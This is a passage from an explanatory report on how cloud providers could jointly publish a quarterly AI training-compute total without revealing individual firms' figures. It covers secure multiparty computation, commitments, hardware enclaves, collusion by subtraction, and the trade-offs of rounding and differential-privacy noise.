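Each provider commits to its shares of the total and the tag, so it can't change them later. The providers reveal the key and open their shares only after all of them have committed, and then check that 123 × 100 equals 192 modulo 1,009.

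Suppose C commits to 700 instead of 690. The total becomes 110, which requires a tag of 413. To match it, C would have to add 221 to its tag share, but it can't calculate that number without the key. Its chance of guessing right is 1 in 1,009 here and negligible with a realistic modulus.

The tags for the providers' figures come from random numbers prepared in advance. The servers use encryption to produce shares of a random number and its tag, then let only A learn the number, say 655. A's figure is 40, so A announces the difference, 394 modulo 1,009. The others can't work out A's figure from 394 because they don't know the 655. All the servers then adjust their shares to turn the tagged 655 into a tagged 40. After that, the tags add up just as the figures do.

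In tests with three computers, Damgård and colleagues needed about 13 milliseconds to prepare each multiplication of hidden numbers and 0.05 milliseconds to carry it out. Computing a plain total doesn't require any of these multiplications.

SPDZ has two drawbacks for a quarterly statistic. When a check fails, the computation stops without identifying the cheater. A dishonest provider can also learn the result and then stop the others from getting it, which no general protocol can rule out when half or more of the parties may cheat. (Nor do the tags expose false figures.)

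For a plain sum, the providers can do without tags and identify the cheater too. They need only apply the Pedersen commitments to each share instead of the whole figure. Provider *i* publishes a code for the share *s*ᵢⱼ that it sends to server *j*:

*C*ᵢⱼ = *u*^(*s*ᵢⱼ) × *v*^(*r*ᵢⱼ).

It also sends server *j* the random number *r*ᵢⱼ in private. The server checks both numbers against the code and reports any mismatch. It then adds up the shares to get *S*ⱼ and the random numbers to get *R*ⱼ. Anyone who receives these two sums can multiply the codes for server *j* and check that the product equals *u*^(*S*ⱼ) × *v*^(*R*ⱼ). If it doesn't, server *j* is at fault. SPDZ would be worth the extra work if the servers also had to compare hidden numbers, as in the private join.

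### Trusting a chip instead

A hardware enclave is another name for a trusted execution environment, which should also stop the computer's owner from reading what is inside. Birgersson, Artho and Balliu (2024), in *Sharing without Showing*, built a system in which people who distrust each other can have an enclave add up their data. For cloud providers it would work as follows:

1. The statistics office publishes a short program with its own public key written into it.
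2. Each provider reads the program, compiles it and calculates its hash, a short code that changes if the program changes.
3. The enclave sends a signed hash of the program it is running. The provider compares the two hashes and checks the signature with the chipmaker.
4. If everything matches, the provider sends the key to its encrypted figure.
5. The enclave decrypts the figures, adds them up and encrypts the total so that only the statistics office can read it.

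The providers don't have to be online for the last step. In tests that included sums and histograms, calculations took on average 1.6 times as long as without protection. An enclave can also run any program, so it could perform the private join without special protocols.

The weakness is that all the figures are in one place in readable form. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes attacks by people with physical access to the chip and flaws that let other programs read protected memory. Anyone who controls the chipmaker's signing keys could also forge the proof of which program is running. The signed hash covers only what the chip measured at the start, so a setting loaded later might change what the program does.

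Gloria Z is mostly concerned with treaties between states, and states would go to greater lengths than a company trying to learn a rival's quarterly figure. But a cloud provider could have physical access to the machine holding its rivals' figures. Birgersson and colleagues ran their prototype on Microsoft's cloud, so Microsoft would have that access in a compute survey run the same way. Their analysis leaves out physical attacks and leaks through shared hardware. An enclave would be safer as a second layer of protection, with each provider running its own MPC server inside one.

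### One quarter from start to finish

Suppose the providers want to publish a total every quarter without letting rivals, officials or outside hosts see any company's figure, and can tolerate an occasional delay. Every provider should then run a server, use additive shares and seal each share. A statistics office should receive the sums. For January to March, the computation could go like this:

1. **Before January.** The providers agree on the list of contributors, the definitions and the table of chip speeds. Outside experts review the code.
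2. **April.** Each provider adds up its training runs. In units of 10²⁰ operations, A has 4,000,000, B has 3,000,000, C has 2,000,000 and D has 1,000,000.
3. **May 15.** Each provider splits its figure into four shares and publishes a code for each. It can no longer change its figure. A public lottery then picks one provider for an audit.
4. **May 16.** Each provider keeps one share and sends the other three to its rivals' servers, which check them against the codes.
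5. **May 17.** Each server adds up the shares and random numbers it holds and sends the two sums, encrypted, to the statistics office.
6. **May 18.** The office checks each server's sums against the codes. It adds up the four sums of shares and gets 10,000,000 units, or 10²⁷ operations.
7. **July 1.** The office publishes the total, along with the sum of the random numbers so that anyone can check it.

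Each provider decides whether to send its sums before seeing the total, so none can see the total and then withhold it from the others. The office could delay the total but could not alter it unnoticed. By July, all the data would be at least three months old, as the former American safety zone required.

The code for a plain sum is short enough to review by hand. Each provider should compile it independently or write its own version from a common specification. That avoids Boston's reliance on code from a single server. Providers can check their compiled programs against each other only if the same source code always produces an identical file, and Gloria Z notes that this is not yet standard practice.

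If a provider misses the May 15 deadline, the office should wait, because publishing a total for three companies and then one for four would reveal the latecomer's figure. If a server breaks down later, its owner can restore the shares from a backup and continue. Any repeat of the computation must use the figures sealed on May 15, because a second total based on revised figures could also reveal a company's data.

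The computation would cost almost nothing because each provider sends only a handful of numbers. Most of the expense would be staff time for accounting, contracts, code review and audits. The Commerce Department's estimate of 5,000 hours a year for reports from up to 15 companies is probably a better guide to the expense than any measurement of computing speed.

The strongest objection is that any one provider can block publication of the total even after submitting its figure. A company that expects a record total to bring new regulation could let its server fail in May. With two outside bodies, it would have no further role after sending its shares. The extra protection may not seem worth this risk, because three colluding providers can find the fourth's figure anyway by subtracting their own figures from the published total.

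Sealed shares at least make it obvious who caused the failure, so a law or contract could penalize that provider. In a voluntary program, a provider could also block the total by refusing to submit a figure, whoever ran the servers. But if a government needs the total every quarter and the providers won't accept a serious penalty for failing to finish, it would be better to have two outside bodies run the servers.

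## Collusion and what the total reveals

Rivals can learn a provider's figure by pooling data that the protocol keeps apart, though choosing the server operators carefully makes this difficult. They can also subtract what they already know from the published total, which cryptography cannot prevent.

### Pooling the shares

If two outside bodies hold the shares, they would both have to pool them to expose a figure. Under an honest-majority protocol with three servers, any two would be enough. If all four providers run servers that only add, A's figure cannot be rebuilt from the shares the other three hold.

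These counts assume that separate organizations control the servers. Liu, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* that two servers in one company's cloud data center do not meet this assumption, because a malicious employee could read the memory of both. The usual advice is to put the servers on different clouds, as the Covid system did, but in a compute survey those clouds belong to contributors.

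The outside bodies should use their own machines instead. An ordinary office computer could add four providers' shares, whereas Liu and colleagues consider calculations that send large amounts of data between servers.

### Orders from courts and governments

A court that wants one provider's figure can order that provider to produce its own records, so it does not need the shares. MPC makes more difference when a litigant wants every provider's figure. If a trusted collector holds all the figures, one order is enough. If two outside bodies hold the shares, the litigant needs an order against each, and the two sets of shares together would reveal all four figures. If every provider runs a server, the litigant needs an order against every provider.

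Putting one of the two bodies abroad would complicate a joint order, but also a lawsuit after a leak, as Lapets and colleagues feared in Boston. Deleting the shares once the total is released seems a better protection. Each provider would keep its own figure and random numbers for audits.

A government agency that runs a server may not be allowed to delete the data it holds. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, studied MPC for the Census Bureau, which has to archive its survey data. JASON's *Secure Computation for Business Data* (2020) gives the bureau two options. It can archive the shares so that restoring the data requires the other operators' consent, or it can combine the shares and give up the protection MPC provides.

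JASON also describes a survey in which businesses split each figure into two shares, one for the Census Bureau and one for the Department of Transportation. Neither agency could read a figure from its share alone, and the law allows the bureau to use its data only for statistics. But both agencies answer to the same president, and Congress could change the law. A provider that mainly fears the government would gain little and would do better with the independent partner that JASON mentions as an alternative. Private hosts with a common owner raise the same problem, because the owner could order both to hand over their shares of the data.

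Lawyers would also have to decide how the law treats a share. *Multi-Regulation Computing* (2022) examines laws on personal data and concludes that the technical guarantees of MPC do not by themselves establish compliance. It recommends asking whether the encoded data still count as personal, whether running the protocol counts as disclosure, and who is liable if something goes wrong. Cloud providers would need similar answers for business secrets, including whether a freedom-of-information request could force an agency to release a share it holds.

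### Subtracting from the total

In the four-provider example, A, B, C and D used 40, 30, 20 and 10 units, and the published total is 100.

| Who pools figures | Their own use | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 40 | B, C and D used 60 |
| A and B | 70 | C and D used 30 |
| A, B and C | 90 | D used 10 |

No protocol that publishes the exact sum can prevent this. If *T* is the total and *K* is any group of contributors, then

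(sum of the figures outside *K*) = *T* − (sum of the figures inside *K*),

and the group knows both terms on the right. For this reason, JASON told the Census Bureau that secure computation is no substitute for reviewing what each published result discloses.

The members of the group do not have to trust each other. A, B and C could use MPC to add up their own figures without showing them to each other, then subtract the result, 90, from 100 to learn that D's figure is 10.

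A provider without a partner can also approximate one rival's figure if it can estimate the others. Suppose A's sales staff estimate C at 20 ± 2 and D at 10 ± 1, where the margins are standard deviations. A subtracts both from 60 and gets 30 for B. If the two errors are independent, the standard deviation of this result is √(2² + 1²) = √5, or about 2.2. A can do this even if B has kept its own information secret, because the rest of the industry is easy to estimate.

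### How secret the figures are

Outsiders already know a good deal about the providers' hardware. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimates how many AI chips each large company owns, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Chips that Google designed itself account for almost 4 million of those, with an estimated range of 3.1 to 4.5 million.

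The estimate for CoreWeave, a cloud company that deals almost entirely in AI computing, is much tighter. In a filing before it went public, CoreWeave reported 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of power capacity at the end of 2024. It then reported its power capacity every quarter, and the figure reached 850 megawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI worked out how much power each kind of chip needs and assumed that CoreWeave bought roughly the same mix as Nvidia's other customers. It estimated 781,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 758,000 to 805,000, or 3 percent either way. As a check, a fleet that size should have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, and CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion.

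Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are harder to estimate. Nvidia says only that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' reports and the companies' capital spending.

The number of chips does not reveal how much training they did, though. At 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip and 40 percent utilization, CoreWeave's fleet could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations in a quarter if it did nothing but train. An outsider who thinks training took between 20 and 60 percent of its time can only narrow the figure to between 0.5 and 1.5 × 10²⁷. That uncertainty is much larger than the effect of a 3 percent error in the chip count. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* says it is quite unclear how the big companies rank their three main uses for chips, which are renting them out, supplying their own AI labs and running other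 products.

A published total would help outsiders guess what share of its computing a provider uses for training. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* puts the chips in operation worldwide at about 16 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. On the same assumptions, those chips could perform 5 × 10²⁸ operations a quarter. Suppose their owners announced a quarterly training total of 10²⁸ operations, a fifth of that capacity. Anyone could apply that fraction to CoreWeave's fleet, whose size is well known, and guess 5 × 10²⁶. Providers differ, so the guess might be far off, but it would have a better basis than a threefold range.

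The 10 percent errors in A's estimates of C and D are therefore optimistic for anyone who relies on public data. The public estimate of Google's own chips is about that precise, before any guess about training. A large provider can probably estimate its rivals' figures more precisely than the public can, because it bids against them for the same customers.

A's errors may not be independent either, as Epoch AI warns about its own ranges. If A bases its estimates for C and D on the same guess about Nvidia's total sales, they will tend to be too high or too low together, and the error for B could reach ±3. If A knows how much C and D bought in total but not how much each bought, the errors offset each other, and the error for B could fall to ±1.

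### What customers and officials can subtract

A large AI developer knows how much training it did at each provider, so it can subtract its own use from the total. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google in 2025. Suppose a developer, X, did 24 units of training at B and 15 at C. X subtracts its 39 units from the total of 100 and learns that all other developers used 61. If X has only one serious competitor, it then has a good idea of how much that competitor is training.

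Developers want to know their rivals' figures. In a memo to investors cited by Epoch AI, OpenAI put Anthropic's data center capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and its own at 1.9 gigawatts.

X could also help a provider. A and X together account for 79 units, which leaves 21 for D and the other customers of B and C. B must therefore have used at least X's 24 units and at most 24 + 21 = 45. Without X's help or any estimates of its own, A would know only that B used between 0 and 60 units.

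Some providers are their rivals' customers, so they can learn about a rival's figure without a colluding partner. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), SpaceX, which owns large AI data centers, rents out capacity to Google. A large customer might know much of its provider's training figure before any survey began, because its own use can make up most of that figure. Amazon, for example, filled a campus in Indiana with about 700,000 of its own chips, reportedly for Anthropic.

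An official who knows one firm's figure can subtract it from the total, just as the firm can. An auditor who has seen D's 10 learns from the total of 100 that the other three used 90. The danger is greater when officials can order three providers to report but have no authority over the fourth, a foreign company, because they can subtract the three figures from the total to get the fourth. A Chinese provider would therefore have good reason to stay out of a joint survey with American providers, as would an American provider invited to join a survey in China.

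Regulators could also use subtraction legitimately. If developers had notified a regulator of training runs that used 85 units in the quarter, and the total was 100, the regulator would know that 15 units went to runs it had not been told about. Some of those runs might fall below the notification threshold or serve other markets, but a large gap would justify asking questions.

### What each remedy costs

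The table shows how precisely A could estimate B's figure under different ways of publishing the total. A still knows C's figure to ±2 and D's to ±1. All errors are standard deviations.

| What the statistics office publishes | A's error for B | Error in the total |
|---|---|---|
| Exact total | 2.2 | 0 |
| Exact total with ten more providers, each known to A as 1 ± 0.5 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Exact total with one more provider, known to A as 25 ± 5 | 5.5 | 0 |
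| Total rounded to the nearest 10 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Total rounded to the nearest 50 | 14.6 | 14.4 |
| Total with noise that blurs 5 units | 7.4 | 7.1 |
| Total with noise that hides a whole firm | 71 | 71 |

Adding contributors is the only remedy that improves the statistic, since the total then covers more of the industry. But adding small clouds does little to hide the large firms' figures. According to Epoch AI, the five largest American owners held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power in late 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. CoreWeave has cited an estimate that it is bigger than the next 15 specialist AI clouds in the United States and Europe combined. One large company whose training is hard to estimate, such as Meta, would protect the others better than ten small clouds. It would also bring the group to Boston's minimum of five contributors.

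A government would lose very little by rounding the total to the nearest 10. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025. If total training grew that fast, it would rise by 41 percent in a quarter, and the rounded figures would show the rise clearly. Rounding to the nearest 50 would show it only crudely, as a step from 100 to 150.

However, rounding interferes with the public check in the design for cloud providers. If the office published the sum of the random numbers alongside a rounded total, anyone could try exact totals until one matched the sealed codes. The office would have to keep that sum secret and instead publish a range proof showing that the sealed total lies between 95 and 105.

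The office would still know the exact total, so government analysts could keep using it. Rivals and outside researchers would have only the rounded figure, so a firm could not subtract its own figure from the exact total to get the exact sum of the others. An official who knew one firm's figure could still work out the sum of the rest.

A yes-or-no answer reveals even less. If the office announces only whether the total reached 90, A learns from a yes that its rivals used at least 50. A yes-or-no answer would be enough for a law that takes effect at a certain level of industry-wide training, but it would not show a trend. If the total quadrupled every year, it would pass a threshold of twice its current level in six months, and the answer would be yes from then on.

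A dishonest provider could also choose what it learns from the answer by entering a false figure. If A entered 30 instead of 40, it would find out whether its rivals used at least 60. Exact totals do not have this weakness, because Baccarini and colleagues prove that what an attacker learns from a sum does not depend on its own input. With a threshold, the providers would need audits to protect both their secrets and the accuracy of the result.

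A compromise would be to announce the quarter in which the total first passes each power of two, such as 64, 128 and 256 units. A government could work out the growth rate from a few announcements. While the total was between 64 and 128, A would know only that its rivals together used between 24 and 88 units.

Delaying the total's release makes what rivals learn from it less valuable. With fourfold annual growth, a year-old figure is a quarter of the current one and a two-year-old figure is a sixteenth. Market shares change more slowly, so rivals might still learn something from old numbers. A government could use a two-year-old total to test forecasts and correct outside estimates, but it would notice a surge in training far too late.

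A long delay would also help with false figures. JASON suggests that once data are no longer sensitive, an analyst could check the individual entries and identify contributors that had misreported. Cloud providers could, for example, agree to open their sealed figures after three years. A provider planning to lie would then have to expect rivals and officials to see its false figure eventually, although they would still need the provider's records to prove the figure false.

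Contracts could discourage collusion while leaving the total exact. Providers could promise not to swap figures and add a similar clause to their contracts with large customers. Server operators could sign something like the non-collusion agreement that the Boston team proposed. But no contract can stop A from subtracting its own 40 from the total, and compensation after a leak would not make the figures secret again.

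### Noise for four firms

Differential privacy is the only remedy here that limits what A learns from the result however much A already knows. To hide a firm completely, the noise has to cover the most that any firm could contribute, and the providers must set that limit without looking at the figures. Suppose they choose 50 units and an epsilon of 1. The standard method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of

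50 ÷ 1 = 50,

and a standard deviation of √2 × 50, or about 71. The true total is only 100. The published number would be off by more than 150 about one time in twenty, and would come out negative about 7 percent of the time. A government could learn almost nothing from it.

Raising epsilon enough to make the total useful would remove the protection. A standard deviation of 5 needs an epsilon of about 14, which allows one firm's presence to change the probability of a result by a factor of more than a million.

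Choosing a different limit would not help either. If *n* firms can each contribute at most *L* units, the total cannot exceed *nL*, while the noise at an epsilon of 1 has a standard deviation of √2 × *L*. The error is therefore at least √2/*n* of the total, or 35 percent for four firms. Reducing it to 10 percent would take 15 firms, all contributing the maximum. The margin in Massachusetts could be as small as 45 people because the noise there only had to hide a single employee rather than a whole employer.

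JASON's scientists described the same conflict in a separate report on the 2020 census. They warned that noise distorts statistics on small groups the most. They called this "precisely what one wants for confidentiality protection" but undesirable for the statistics themselves (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, 2020).

Cloud providers could add only enough noise to obscure the size of a firm's figure, not the fact that it contributed, much as Webb and colleagues propose for business statistics. With a noise scale of 5, a rival could not easily tell whether B used 30 units or 25, because no published result would be more than 2.7 times as likely in one case as in the other. The published total would be within 15 units of the truth 95 percent of the time, and a 41 percent rise in a quarter would usually be noticeable. However, four quarterly releases could raise the factor of 2.7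 to about 55 if the two possible figures for B differed by 5 units each time.

Nobody who might subtract known figures from the total should know the noise. If A generated it, A could remove it and recover the exact total. The statistics office could add the noise after receiving the exact total, but providers would then have to trust the office with that total. Alternatively, each server could add its own random noise to its sum before sending it. Colluding servers could remove the noise they had added, so the other servers would have to add enough noise on their own.
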